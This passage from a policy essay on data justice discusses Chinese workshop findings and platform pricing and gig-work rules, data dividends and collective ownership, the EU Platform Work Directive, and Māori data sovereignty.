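The groups tended to agree that a Chinese discussion of power should focus on helping the government regulate companies, although they also talked about strengthening individuals. Their high score for power did not mean that they wanted to restrain the state. Knowledge scored best for usability because it seemed politically neutral. Participation scored worst because the groups thought most citizens lacked both the interest and the skills. Most groups still hoped that a professional organisation might take part on citizens' behalf.

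The groups then scored the pillars again for three cases: discriminatory pricing, delivery riders, and the health app that the government ran during the pandemic. The app used location and phone data to give each person a green, yellow or red code. It did not explicitly ask for consent, and nobody could opt out. The next table lists relevance before usability. It corrects errors in two usability averages from Open Data China, which printed 3.6 for knowledge in the riders' case and 2.8 for identity in the health app's.

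| Pillar | Discriminatory pricing | Delivery riders | State health app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 3.0 / 2.6 | 3.2 / 2.6 | 5.0 / 2.8 |
| Equity | 4.2 / 3.2 | 3.0 / 2.4 | 3.4 / 3.8 |
| Knowledge | 3.6 / 3.2 | 3.2 / 2.6 | 3.6 / 2.8 |
| Access | 3.2 / 2.6 | 3.8 / 3.2 | 3.6 / 2.2 |
| Participation | 2.4 / 4.0 | 3.2 / 4.2 | 3.2 / 2.0 |
| Identity | 4.2 / 3.0 | 3.6 / 2.8 | 3.4 / 2.6 |

With only five groups, a single group changing its score from 1 to 5 moves the average by 0.8, so most of the differences in the table mean little. Two results are more consistent. All five groups gave power the maximum score for relevance to the health app, the only score in either exercise on which they all agreed. All five also considered participation less workable for the health app than for delivery riders. Four groups scored participation as more workable for pricing than for the health app, and one scored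 the two equally.

These results are in some tension with the main finding that people in China worry little about the government's use of data. A high relevance score doesn't necessarily indicate worry, since someone can see that a compulsory app involves state power and still approve of it, as several interviewees did when they argued that it had spared most residents from quarantine. But the groups did notice the state's power when they considered a specific state system, even though their general discussion of power had been mainly about companies.

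The participation scores suggest another explanation for the apparent lack of concern. Open Data China wonders whether people pay little attention to power between citizens and government because "they do not think it is possible to make any changes". If so, people who complain only about platforms would be choosing complaints that might succeed, whether or not they trust the government. The study's questions covered what was relevant and feasible but not what people would change if they could, so its results cannot distinguish contentment from resignation.

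### The case for starting with prices and pay

This understanding deserves to be taken seriously, even if the headline overstates how common it is, because people know when they have lost money. A rider can point to a deduction from his pay without any theory of surveillance. Open Data China found that the public already had experience of such cases, which made them an easy way to start a conversation about data justice. The affected communities in Africa that CIPESA's respondents described often lacked that starting point.

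The remedies are also feasible. A company can lengthen a deadline or cancel a fine without constitutional change, and the workshop groups thought that participation could work in companies. They were less hopeful about power, whose usability was about as low for the two platform cases as for the health app. They may have believed that users could get a platform to hear their concerns but could not change who controlled it.

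Supporters of this view put most of their hope in the state. One interviewee, the founder of an environmental organisation, said that companies change only when they and their investors really lose money, and that a big government should be able to make this happen. A single customer has little chance against a platform. She may not be able to prove that it overcharged her, because she sees only her own price, while a regulator can demand to see what every customer was charged.

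The riders are complaining about the danger of being hit by a car as well as about pay, so it is also unfair to call their complaint narrow. A deadline they can meet safely is at least as basic a demand as privacy. The economic understanding identifies significant injustices, though it misses many others.

### Rules on prices

The Chinese state has acted on both complaints. In the first half of 2021, Guangzhou officials called a meeting about discriminatory pricing, and ten leading internet companies, including JD.com and Meituan, then signed a commitment to fair competition. National rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022, the same month as the Open Data China study. Article 21, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2022), forbids providers from using algorithms to set unreasonably different prices or other terms based on consumers' habits and tendencies. Article 20 requires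 platforms that dispatch workers to protect their pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that assign orders and calculate pay, working time and rewards.

A weakness of Articles 20 and 21 is that the rules set no fines for breaching them and only direct officials to apply other relevant laws. Several other breaches, such as failing to tell users how an algorithm works, carry fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The final text also dropped the draft's ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags". The government thus kept the protection against unfair prices but removed one that might have helped people whom a platform had labelled by sex or ethnicity.

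A 2025 draft amendment to China's pricing law would bar businesses from using data or algorithms for unfair pricing. In China Daily's *Pricing law overhaul to ensure fair competition* (2025), Meng Yanbei, a law professor at Renmin University, called it a direct response to platforms that overcharge loyal customers. In January 2026 regulators released measures on online trading platforms that also prohibited the practice. Detailed rules on platform pricing took effect on 10 April 2026 and apply for five years.

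Article 15 of the April rules prohibits platforms from charging consumers different prices under the same conditions based on information such as their ability or willingness to pay. But the ban applies to prices set "without consumers' knowledge", according to the translation in PPC Land's *China mandates new rules targeting platform pricing and behavioral tracking compliance*, so the test is whether the platform disclosed the pricing. The ban could prohibit a secret discount for poor passengers but allow an announced surcharge on rich ones, so it does not settle the workshop group's question about who benefits.

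The rules protect merchants as well as consumers. Platforms may not force merchants to cut prices or match the lowest price elsewhere, and must consult them for at least seven days before changing fees. Allen & Gledhill's *China's new internet platform pricing rules* (2026) explains that the government wants to curb "involution-style" competition, or prolonged price wars, in sectors such as food delivery. In June 2026 the market regulator went further with draft rules on food-delivery subsidies, according to AsiaOne's *China issues draft rules on food delivery subsidy* (2026). Restaurants that have had to pay for discounts would benefit, but customers who enjoyed the cheap meals might not, so the state's aims only partly overlap with consumers' complaints.

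Regulators can act fast. After receiving complaints in 2025 that Trip.com, the country's largest online travel platform, was imposing unfair terms on hotels, they opened an investigation in January 2026. On 25 July they imposed a penalty of 5.179 billion yuan (about $760 million) and ordered the company to return another 122 million yuan to hotels, according to Xinhua's *Chinese regulator fines Ctrip operator for monopoly abuses* (2026). By comparison, the Hague case about SyRI took about two years and ended without a fine.

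The complaints, however, concerned the treatment of hotels, and the regulator treated harm to consumers mainly as a result of harm to competition. It is harder to tell whether personalized pricing has become less common. China Daily reported that shortly before the April rules took effect, regulators told some platforms to correct pricing problems immediately. Under those rules, platforms are not penalized for minor, harmless breaches that they correct promptly. The authorities have banned much the same practice several times since 2022, which suggests that the earlier bans did not end it.

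### Rules on delivery work

The changes for riders are easier to observe. Ordinary work-injury insurance in China generally requires an employment relationship, which many riders lack because they work for several platforms or change jobs often. In 2022, the government began piloting a scheme that covers any injury that occurs while a worker is carrying out a platform order, and riders pay nothing. The scheme became national on 1 July 2026 and covered 34.59 million people by the end of that month, according to Xinhua's *(China Economic Roundtable) China Focus* (2026). Cai Daizhu, a 24-year-old rider in Ningxia who injured a knee ligament less than a month into the job, was entitled to about 28,000 yuan.

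The delivery deadline has also changed. On 31 July 2026, Meituan and the Suzhou traffic police began feeding traffic-signal data into the delivery algorithm so that the countdown stops while a rider waits at a red light. By 25 August, riders' red-light violations in the urban area had fallen by 27.5 per cent and their accident rate by 12.4 per cent, according to Xinhua's *Across China* (2026). Meituan and two competitors promised a similar pause in Beijing.

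These figures are encouraging, but they come from the state news agency and cover less than four weeks, in which accident numbers can easily rise or fall by chance. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) also reports that a typhoon hit Suzhou early in August and that platforms suspended deliveries in some areas. A comparison with a similar city where the countdown kept running would better show what the pause achieved. The fall in violations is the more believable of the two results, because the pause removes the reason for running the light.

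Riders describe other improvements, but these vary from place to place. Zhai Zhongguo, who delivers food in Tianjin, noticed that orders normally due in 30 minutes were allowed about 50 in heavy rain. JD pays some riders a monthly hot-weather allowance of 300 yuan, while a Meituan rider in Nanchang said he received none. Riders have less protection when their safety depends on an employer's generosity than when they have a legal claim.

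The government has begun to provide such claims. In April 2026, the Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines under which workers must have the right to be informed about algorithm rules, to take part in making them and to choose among them. Platforms should also hear from trade unions and workers' representatives before they change how they assign orders, set pay or estimate delivery times. Participation has therefore become official policy towards companies. The workshop groups considered it the least usable pillar in China, but thought it might work with companies.

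The state still controls much of this participation. China allows only one trade union federation, which the Party leads, so riders can tell Meituan what is wrong with its algorithm but may not form an independent union to do so. The guidelines' stated purpose is to strengthen the "service and management" of these workers, as translated by Sinocism (2026).

In October 2026 the labour ministry proposed the first national regulation devoted to gig workers. *China Unveils First Nationwide Labor Rules to Protect Gig Economy Workers* (Tang, 2026) reports that the draft has 54 articles and that the ministry took comments until 8 November. The regulation would limit fines and prevent platforms from using workers' spending on their own equipment to push their net pay below the minimum wage. If a worker challenged their pay or hours, the company would have to investigate and reply within 48 hours.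 According to Sixth Tone's *China Drafts Landmark Gig Worker Labor Rights Rules* (2026), a human would have to review any decision with significant consequences, such as banning an account.

The courier's claim in the delivery case could fail under the GDPR if a manager had reviewed the deduction, but the Chinese draft would get him an answer about his pay either way. The economic and rights-based understandings sometimes lead to nearly the same remedy, and here the labour rule would be easier for him to use.

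The draft does not cover people who use platforms to run their own businesses, and platforms have had an incentive to push workers into that category. The draft would forbid platforms from inducing workers to register as independent businesses, but enforcing this ban would require detecting violations among millions of riders and drivers. CNA's *No easy gig* (2026) reports that analysts also doubt that companies under financial pressure will comply fully.

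The riders' long wait also qualifies the argument that a strong state acts quickly. The story about the algorithm shocked the country in 2020, but the delivery countdown did not stop at red lights until July 2026. The state moved fast against Trip.com once it had decided to, but riders could not force it to act. With an enforceable right, they could at least have started a case in the meantime.

### People whom the census misses

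Data injustices also occur outside platforms. Two of Open Data China's interviewees described groups that the national census, held every ten years, does not record properly. Same-sex couples cannot marry in China, and they cannot report on the census form that they live as partners. The census also misrecords children who move to the cities with their parents, so these children do not appear in local statistics and the authorities allocate too few education and health resources to the places where they live.

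Three of the five workshop groups were unsure whether the question about couples was a matter of data justice. Doubters said that the cause lay in society and that any remedy should focus on changing the social system. Two groups gave the same reason for excluding the case of India's open land records, although cases like it had helped inspire the idea of information justice.

The doubters have a point about marriage, because a new box on the form would not give a couple any of the rights of spouses. Their argument is weaker for the migrant children, because a city that counted them correctly could plan enough school places for them next year, even if nothing else in society had changed. The children's loss is also material, so an understanding of data justice focused on money and services ought to include them. The popular version in the study leaves them out because it is about disputes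 with companies, and their dispute is with the state.

The participants' own backgrounds also affected what they considered relevant. Two groups gave identity the top score for relevance to China in general, and both included people who worked or volunteered on women's or LGBT issues. The other three gave it a 3. One group said that identity seemed remote in the abstract, but that a specific case made it easier to imagine being the weaker party. The scores support this only for pricing, where the average rose to 4.2 from 3.8 for China in general. For riders and the health app, it fell slightly.

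Officials can also misuse data. Interviewees described a local government that sent water trucks to spray a road ten minutes before a sensor measured dust there, at 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. The people who breathed the dust for the rest of the day had a complaint about data that platform rules would not address.

Some of the rules that protect consumers also increase the state's control over information. The 2022 rules on algorithms are meant to give delivery riders rest and shoppers fair prices, but they also require platforms to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and forbid them to distribute news from outlets that the state has not approved. A rider who welcomes Article 20 may never notice these provisions, and would have no reason to object to them if data justice meant only fair treatment by companies.

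The study also contains the beginnings of a more ambitious economic claim. Six of the 12 interviewees had mentioned the distribution of data and its benefits, and Shanghai had just opened an exchange for trading data. One of the six, a professor of human-rights law, asked whether people should receive a share when companies use their data to make them spend more. Some workshop participants said they had never considered this. His question challenged platforms' ownership of what they learn from customers and riders, which fair prices and safe deadlines would leave unchanged.

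## Data justice as a fair share of the value of data

The economic understanding of data justice has a narrow and a wide form. The narrow form covers only complaints about prices, pay and working conditions. The wide form concerns who owns data, who profits from it and who controls the work it helps to manage. The human-rights professor's question to Open Data China belongs to the wide form. The courier in the delivery case holds the narrow view if he only wants the company to cancel a fine, but the wide view if he wants a say in the algorithm or part of what the company earns from records of his trips.

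Leslie and colleagues mainly meant the narrow form when they wrote that some societies may view data justice "more narrowly in economic terms". But the Global Partnership on AI, for which they were working, also released Singh and Gurumurthy's *Primer on Data and Economic Justice* and the *Data Justice Policy Brief* (2022) by Gilwald, Howson and colleagues. The writers came from IT for Change, a non-profit in India, and Research ICT Africa, a think tank in Cape Town. Both organisations have made much larger economic claims than the shoppers and riders in the Chinese study.

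### Paying people for their data

The simplest proposal is to pay each person for their data. In 2018 the economist Glen Weyl, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and three co-authors argued that society should treat data as labour. When people post, rate or drive, they supply data that technology companies need, but they have learned to think of it as a by-product of using a free service. If data were labour, a company would have to estimate how much each contribution improved its product and pay accordingly, much as some employers pay by the piece. A courier whose trips helped the app estimate travel times on a steep hill would earn a small fee.

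A data dividend would avoid the need to measure the value of each person's data. The government would tax companies that profit from data and pay every resident the same amount, as Alaska does with income from its oil fund. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, proposed a data dividend in 2019 but left the details open.

Either scheme would be a way to acknowledge that users help create a platform's wealth. But paying for each contribution also encourages people to give up more data, especially if they are poor. Emir and Aisha in Jakarta, who would accept tracking in return for a stable connection, would probably accept it for cash too.

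The amounts would also be small. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, made a net profit of about $60.5 billion in 2025. About 3.58 billion people used at least one of its apps on an average day that December.

$60.5 billion ÷ 3.58 billion people ≈ $17 per person per year

Even if Meta gave its entire profit to its users, each would get about $1.40 a month. A one-off tax charge of nearly $16 billion reduced that year's profit, but adding it back raises the annual payment only to about $21. For comparison, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a survey of about 1,000 platform workers in Paris and Bordeaux, who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. A full-time courier would gain more in a week from a raise of one euro an hour than in a year from a user's share of Meta's profit.

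The calculation shows that dividing profits equally among users cannot replace a wage, but not that a person's data is worth $17. Some of Meta's profit comes from its engineers' work and its market power, and users already receive a free service in exchange for their data. The average also obscures large regional differences. In the last quarter of 2023, Facebook's revenue per user was about $68 in the United States and Canada, compared with about $13 worldwide.

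Users as a group can have substantial bargaining power even if each would receive only a small payment. Meta would lose almost nothing if one woman left, because it can guess her tastes from people like her, but it would have no advertising business if everybody left. One person selling her data therefore has almost no power over the price, which is why Weyl, Lanier and their co-authors suggested that data workers might need unions. Pooling the payments would also make the money more useful, since a city with three million daily users would receive about $50 million a year.

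### Bargaining over data at work

Trade unions already negotiate on behalf of groups, and IT for Change's *Towards Workers’ Data Collectives* (2020) proposes that they also take collective control of data about workers and their work. Unions would first have to win better data rights in companies and persuade governments to close gaps in regulation.

In the delivery case, suppose that 500 couriers ask the company for their trip records and pass them to a union. The union could work out how long couriers wait unpaid, what they earn per hour and whether those who refuse an order get worse ones afterwards. No courier could learn this from their own records alone. The union could then demand pay for waiting and longer deadlines in heavy rain, and call a strike if the company refused. An agreement would change the algorithm for everyone, including couriers who never asked to see their data.

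These systems can weaken strikes, which gives unions another reason to care about them. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully reduced workers' access to later shifts after they missed shifts, even if they had been ill or on strike.

McCann and Cruz-Santiago (2022) argue in *Labour/data justice* that writing on data justice should cover work. They observe that this literature has concentrated on surveillance and the collection of data about populations, and that working life has not been a central concern. Even where it discusses work, it seldom analyses legislation, court decisions or collective agreements.

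To fill the gap, they apply a model of "unacceptable" work, a term the International Labour Organization (ILO) uses for work that denies basic rights, endangers workers or keeps households in extreme poverty. The model has twelve dimensions, and they consider six especially relevant to data: income, security, working time, equality and dignity, the organisation of work, and legal protection. These overlap in practice. An employer that can measure time in fine detail can also split the working day into short pieces, which makes both hours and income uncertain. A customer's rating can threaten a driver's job even though it makes no allowance for traffic or the driver's health.

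McCann and Cruz-Santiago regard platform work as the extreme case of a change that also affects ordinary jobs. They are also interested in how workers can use data to claim their legal rights, and want research that treats workers as partners in producing knowledge. They offer a conceptual framework and do not test whether bargaining works. Dencik cites research suggesting that workplaces with works councils or co-determination laws, under which employees share in certain company decisions, are much better equipped to deal with these problems. Such institutions are common in Germany and Sweden, but few couriers anywhere have them.

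### Communities as owners

Workplace bargaining does little for people who have no employer to bargain with, such as passengers and residents. In *Economic Rights in a Data-Based Society*, Singh (2020) therefore proposes that communities own data collectively. He argues that a few digital corporations now hold society's data, and that a fair economy, good public services and democratic government require wider access to it.

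Claims to a fair share of the value of data concern poorer countries as well as cities. A policy brief for T20 Brasil, the think-tank group that advised Brazil's G20 presidency, repeats an estimate from 2020 or earlier that the United States and China account for over 90 per cent of the market value of the 70 largest platforms. Africa and Latin America together account for 1 per cent. This imbalance explains why researchers in India and South Africa consider ownership a question of justice between countries.

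Singh's *What if the citizens of Berlin owned Uber's data* gives the example of Berlin's residents holding the economic rights to records of rides in their city. Planners could then use the records to decide where to put cycle lanes and bus routes. A law would have to require Uber to hand over the records, and a public body would have to remove personal details and set terms of use. That body might let planners and a drivers' cooperative use the data for free but charge Uber for commercial use.

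A community could hold its data through a cooperative, whose members own it and vote on its use, or through a data trust, whose trustees manage it for other people's benefit. Dencik describes a trust as an independent intermediary between data subjects and data collectors, and groups it with approaches based on individual rights. A trust might negotiate well for its beneficiaries without giving them a vote. *African data trusts*, a Research ICT Africa paper, finds serious limits to importing trust models into Africa and recommends building collective arrangements from the bottom up.

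Research ICT Africa's *Data, AI and society* (2020) bases its approach to data justice on theories of the commons, which concern resources that many people share. Many groups can use the same transport dataset without using it up, unlike a stock of fish, which runs out if everyone takes from it. Research ICT Africa therefore wants to consider what users could do with data, not only what its commercial suppliers can earn. For example, a record of bus passengers may be very valuable to a village that needs a bus, even if it is worth little to an advertiser.

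In 2022 the think tank convened a discussion at the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting on internet policy. According to Connected by Data's *IGF 2022 How can data justice be realised practically?*, the discussion was to consider collective rights and the rights of people excluded by data systems. Paying each Meta user $17 would give these excluded people nothing, but they could benefit from a bus route or clinic that a government planned using shared data.

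The hardest problem with community ownership is deciding who acts for the community. Indigenous peoples who claim their data often have institutions of their own, but Uber's passengers in Berlin have only the city and the state. Officials could use the ride records to plan a bus route or to find out who attended a protest. In a country where the state is the worst abuser of personal data, community ownership could easily lead to more abuse.

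### Dencik's argument for collectivity

Dencik finds the same preference for individual solutions across European policy, business and campaigning. Policymakers have tried to build a common market for digital services, and to correct its side effects largely by protecting individual rights and requiring safeguards such as impact assessments. Technology companies have written ethical codes that leave their business models intact. Some campaigners promote ethical data use as a competitive advantage, which helps them influence companies and raise money but makes their case depend on ethical data use being profitable. In her terms, these responses "individualise" justice by reducing it to a matter of harm to one person, and "marketise" it by seeking the remedy in the market.

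Her alternative draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's 2008 book *Rescuing Justice and Equality*. Cohen argued against John Rawls, who accepted inequalities that benefit the worst off, for example because talented people produce more if they can earn more. Cohen replied that the extra pay is often necessary only because talented people choose to withhold their effort without it, and that they would not demand so much if they really believed in equality. He concluded that justice applies to how people treat one another in everyday life as well as to public institutions.

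Platform owners could use Rawls's argument to defend their profits, saying the prospect of wealth led them to build an app that poor people use for free. Cohen would ask whether they could have built it for less. Dencik adopts Cohen's view that justice concerns relationships throughout society and combines it with Marxist work on exploitation and feminist work on empowerment. On this view, the main injustice in the delivery case is that the company can watch, time and pay couriers on its own terms, and paying them for their data would not change that.

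This is a good objection to individual payments, but "collectivity" does not settle who should decide. Riders and customers are both groups, and they may disagree about how fast a meal should arrive. For this problem, Cohen's argument about personal choices is less useful to Dencik than Salomé Viljoen's proposal that democratic institutions balance the competing interests of everyone affected by a data system.

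Collective power cannot simply replace individual rights either. The union in the example relies on each courier's right of access to assemble its records, and a courier who disagrees with the union needs some protection from it. Dencik recognises that data rights can be useful, so her argument is best understood as a claim about priorities.

### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), partly contradicts her account of European policy because it gives workers collective as well as individual rights. It also followed years of open conflict. In Spain, a riders' movement won a 2020 Supreme Court ruling that food couriers were employees, and the government passed a Rider Law the next year. EU member states twice rejected agreed texts of the directive. Eunews (2024) reported that in early 2024 France voted against it and Germany,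 Greece and Estonia abstained, which was enough to block it, and that there were complaints of aggressive lobbying.

A compromise in March left the most important decisions to national governments, according to Fortune's *EU deal that would treat 5.5 million Deliveroo, Uber Eats, Bolt* (2024). Only Germany abstained from the final vote in October (De La Feld, *The EU directive on riders and digital workers passes its final hurdle*, 2024).

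The directive's main rules are as follows:

- If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee, and the platform must prove otherwise.
- Platforms must explain what data their automated systems use, which factors matter most, and on what grounds they can suspend an account or refuse pay.
- Only a human being may suspend or dismiss a worker. Workers can also request a review of decisions that an automated system takes or supports, and the platform must answer in writing within two weeks.
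- Platforms may not process data about workers' emotions or private conversations, collect data about them when they are not working or offering to work, or use data to predict whether they will organise.
- Platforms must inform and consult workers' representatives about substantial changes to these systems. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country must pay the reasonable costs of an expert to advise them.
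- Workers must be able to contact one another and their representatives through private channels that the platform does not monitor.

These rules would help the courier in cases the GDPR might not cover, because they also apply to decisions that an automated system supports but does not make. He could also ask the platform to send his records directly to a third party, such as his union.

A courier's collective rights depend on his employment status. The rules on explanations and prohibited data also protect self-employed couriers, but the duty to consult covers only employees' representatives. A self-employed courier could learn how the algorithm sets his pay, but the company would not have to consult anyone representing him before changing the algorithm. The European Commission estimates that one in five platform workers is wrongly classified as self-employed, so the presumption of employment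 matters a great deal for bargaining.

The directive also requires governments to encourage collective bargaining, but it does not oblige a platform to reach an agreement. It gives workers no share in the profits from their data and no ownership of it beyond the right to take a copy elsewhere. Its place in the wide economic understanding therefore depends on its rules about control of work.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to Haász (2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About ten more had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark,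 that had not published a draft.

Unions warned that some governments planned to weaken their existing labour laws, as Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. The directive includes a provision that it is not a valid ground for reducing workers' existing protection, but someone would have to enforce that too.

Enforcement can take a long time, as it has in Spain. Some companies changed their practices after the Rider Law, but Glovo, the largest, kept hiring riders as self-employed contractors, according to EUobserver. Social Europe's *EU pushes to reclassify platform workers but how will platforms react* describes a company that made cosmetic changes and had faced no penalties a year after the law took effect. The Spanish authorities are now seeking about €450 million from Glovo in contributions and fines. The Rider Law also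 gives workers' representatives the right to know the rules behind an algorithm. But Bot Populi's *Can the new ILO Convention on Decent Work in the Platform Economy*, an account by a union official, reports that they have made little use of this right because neither unions nor inspectors have enough technical expertise.

### Economic demands and political authority

The directive's history suggests that making economic demands about data does not mean accepting authority. Riders took companies to court, and several governments resisted the law the riders wanted. The conflict has continued internationally. In June 2026 the International Labour Conference adopted the first binding global treaty on platform work by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The US and New Zealand governments voted against it. Bot Populi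 reports that American employers were so angry about an earlier proposal to give workers access to source code that they urged their government to stay in the ILO just to oppose it.

These campaigns accepted the state's authority, since they asked courts and parliaments to restrain companies. Singh's proposal depends on the state even more, because a public body would probably have to collect and manage the community's data. So a person can distrust large companies, rely heavily on the state and hold an ambitious economic view of data justice. The Data Justice project's phrase about accepting the authority of "government, business or both" covers this case only loosely.

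An economic proposal can be ambitious without being radical. A government could tax platforms heavily and pay everyone a data dividend without letting anyone influence how the government or the companies use the data. Workers who bargain with platforms ask for less money from data but gain some power. That power depends on whether they can organise independently, which Chinese riders cannot do. The European directive bars platforms from monitoring workers' private channels, which makes it easier for workers to organise against the company.

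Economic demands can therefore challenge corporate power as seriously as resistance does, particularly when they concern ownership or control of work. They are less suited to people who want a data system to end. In the delivery case, the company might offer the Indigenous community a vote on how it uses the maps and a generous share of the income, and the community might still want the company to stop mapping the community's land.

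## Data justice as resistance to state and corporate control

Many of the British activists whom Dencik and colleagues interviewed in 2015 had belonged to a group that undercover police infiltrated, or knew someone who had. An anti-fracking campaigner said police had turned up at meetings and rung venues to warn them against hosting the group. Even so, the researchers found that most of the activists "out-sourced" resistance to surveillance to digital-rights organisations and technology activists. The researchers had picked groups with a more or less adversarial relationship to the state, so other campaigners were probably even less involved in resisting surveillance.

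Activists needed digital platforms for organising, even though the platforms exposed them to surveillance. An organiser for ACORN, which campaigns on housing, used software that drew supporters' social media profiles into a database. The People's Assembly Against Austerity could quickly invite five or six thousand people to an event through Facebook. Some activists therefore protected themselves by saying less. One from the Muslim Council of Wales advised people to consider, before making a statement, how others might misconstrue it. Several interviewees thought only radicals needed to worry about surveillance, a belief that may discourage moderate campaigners from becoming more radical.

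Dencik and colleagues argued that leaving the subject to specialists had narrowed the debate. Digital-rights groups often saw targeted surveillance as a harmless alternative to mass surveillance, although the usual targets are minorities and political activists. Technology companies could pose as the public's protectors by adding encryption, even though they profit from collecting data.

Advocates of data justice hoped the idea would bring technical and social-justice activists together. Encryption helps protect a housing campaigner from police who use data to monitor them, for example, but it doesn't stop landlords from using data to decide which tenants to refuse.

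Still, the British groups had institutions to turn to. Campaigners took GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which held that some of the agency's activities were unlawful. The case for resistance is stronger where people have good reason to distrust such tribunals as well as the intelligence agencies.

### When the wrongdoer offers the remedy

Suppose a colonial government surveys a people's land, registers it under settlers' names and uses the register to defend the settlers' title. A later government now holds the same people's health, school and police records, and offers them privacy rights and a share of any income from the data. Though the offer may be sincere and may improve people's lives, the state still decides what to record about them, which of its courts will hear their complaints and whether they can complain as a people, and it can take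 back what it has granted.

Negotiating a fair price has a similar weakness, because a community that bargains over a map of its land has already accepted that the map is for sale.

More accurate data may even make matters worse. Police looking for opposition supporters, for example, will find a register more useful if every address in it is correct. *Assessing Data Justice in Uganda* (2022), by the Women of Uganda Network (WOUGNET), repeats the London team's warning that an oppressive regime will amplify oppression "regardless of how perfect the data system is".

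The resistance-oriented understanding therefore starts with Fraser's third question, about who has the authority to settle a dispute. On this view, justice requires that the people a system dominates can reform it, take it over or stop it. The strength of this argument depends on the history of the institutions involved. It is weak where courts will rule against their own government, as the Hague court did over SyRI, and strong where the courts took part in the original wrong.

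Supporters can add that people practised this form of data justice before academics named it. *Data Justice Stories* (2022), the Data Justice project's collection of cases, traces the idea to the long struggles of activists and affected communities. The Māori and Ugandan pilot studies, which the London team cited for its claim about resistance, support this argument in different ways.

### A Māori team rewrites the questions

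The Alan Turing Institute asked Digital Natives Academy, which has supported digital skills in Māori communities, to study how people there experienced data and AI. The Academy's *Māori & Data* (2022) reports that the draft questions alarmed the five Māori experts in its advisory group. They wanted to know who was asking for Māori data and why, and whether they could trust a British group with their knowledge. They thought the questions "look western, smell colonial" and that someone might later commercialise the answers without permission.

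The team therefore dropped the project's approach and adopted Kaupapa Māori research, which it explains as doing things the Māori way. The main method was wānanga, an open discussion in which people share their expertise and build on what others know. The interviews began with a list of Māori words. The researchers asked participants which words stood out, which were missing and how they understood the words in digital settings. They then discussed treaties and the control of data, and showed participants the six pillars only after that.

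This order makes the findings more credible, because participants set out their own terms before judging the London team's. The advisers' wording may also have influenced the answers, but at least that influence came from Māori experts.

The 35 participants were 15 developers, 14 community leaders and 6 policymakers. The team and its advisers chose them as acknowledged leaders in data and AI. Thirteen held advanced degrees, and 25 were at least moderately familiar with data and algorithms. Digital Natives Academy summarises what "contributors" felt without counting how many held each opinion. The study is therefore good evidence of what Māori specialists argue, but weaker evidence of what the more than 700,000 people with Māori ancestry think.

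### Why they preferred "data sovereignty"

Participants objected to the term "data justice" partly because it reminded them of courts that had done great damage to Māori communities and, in their view, were still doing it. The team wrote that the word "justice" had never been applied fairly to Māori, and offered *tikanga* instead, the practice of doing things in the correct way. A court can follow all its own rules and still violate tikanga.

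The participants also found the pillars too generic. When writers promise access for everybody in a guide, they have some normal person in mind, and the participants asked who that person was. A few suspected that data justice was really about controlling data for the benefit of Western countries.

They already knew the term "data sovereignty", and it centred the conversation on the imbalance of power. Digital Natives Academy quotes the movement's definitions. Māori data is digital or digitisable information or knowledge "about or from Māori people", their language, culture, resources or environments. Māori data sovereignty refers to the inherent rights and interests Māori have in the collection, ownership and application of this data. "Inherent" means that these rights do not depend on the New Zealand government granting them.

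Te Mana Raraunga's *Our Data, Our Sovereignty, Our Future*, the website of the Māori Data Sovereignty Network, distinguishes Māori data sovereignty from Indigenous data sovereignty and from data sovereignty in the usual sense. Suppose an American company stores recordings of Māori elders on a server in Australia. Under data sovereignty in the usual sense, Australian law applies, because data is subject to the laws of the country where it is stored. Under Indigenous data sovereignty, the recordings are subject to the laws of the nation they came from. Māori data sovereignty requires that Māori govern the recordings. Moving the server to Auckland would not be enough, because New Zealand's parliament would still make the rules.

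The claim rests on Māori history. Māori chiefs signed a declaration of independence in 1835 and Te Tiriti o Waitangi, a treaty with the British Crown, in 1840. In the following decades, settlers waged war on Māori, confiscated their land and suppressed their language. Participants saw the control of data as part of the same process. They also held that the treaty made Māori the government's partners. When a ministry releases its data about Māori as open data, for anyone to use, it treats its partner as just another member of the public and gives Māori no say in what it collects or releases.

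Archives raise a similar problem. Libraries, museums and universities hold much material that non-Māori researchers collected to study Māori. Open data policies may allow Māori technologists to use it, but the institutions still own it, and the technologists cannot move it elsewhere.

Two more Māori words explain why neither privacy nor payment would satisfy the participants. Data is a *taonga*, or treasure, whose value comes from the people or places it represents, so paying more for it would not resolve their objection. Data can also give or take away *mana*, meaning authority and standing. The team complained that others had long used figures as negative markers against Māori communities. A table of Māori exam failures may diminish the people it describes even if it is accurate, names nobody and complies with every privacy law.

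Companies were also part of the problem. Participants identified Meta as the largest digital holder of Māori data. Some wanted to keep cultural data in the country, but this was almost impossible to do while keeping up with current technology, because the major data-centre companies were abroad. Sovereignty therefore requires money and equipment as well as recognition.

### From recognition to implementation

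The organised movement is about as old as the academic term. In July 2015, Māori researchers attended a workshop in Australia on what the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples might mean for data. That October, participants at a meeting in Hopuhopu agreed to form a network, Te Mana Raraunga, and members approved its charter at Papakura Marae in Auckland in April 2016. The network has since made submissions on laws and policies, published tools and advised organisations.

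By 2022, according to Digital Natives Academy, the government accepted the movement as legitimate and was spending money to learn how to share power over data with Māori. In 2025 the network's members met at the University of Waikato to plan the next decade. They wanted to continue their advocacy and training, but also to concentrate on implementation and on sharing stories of success. This suggests that the debate has shifted from whether Māori have a claim to how they can exercise it. However, these are the network's own plans, and they do not show how much data Māori now control.

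### The identity register and the Ugandan study

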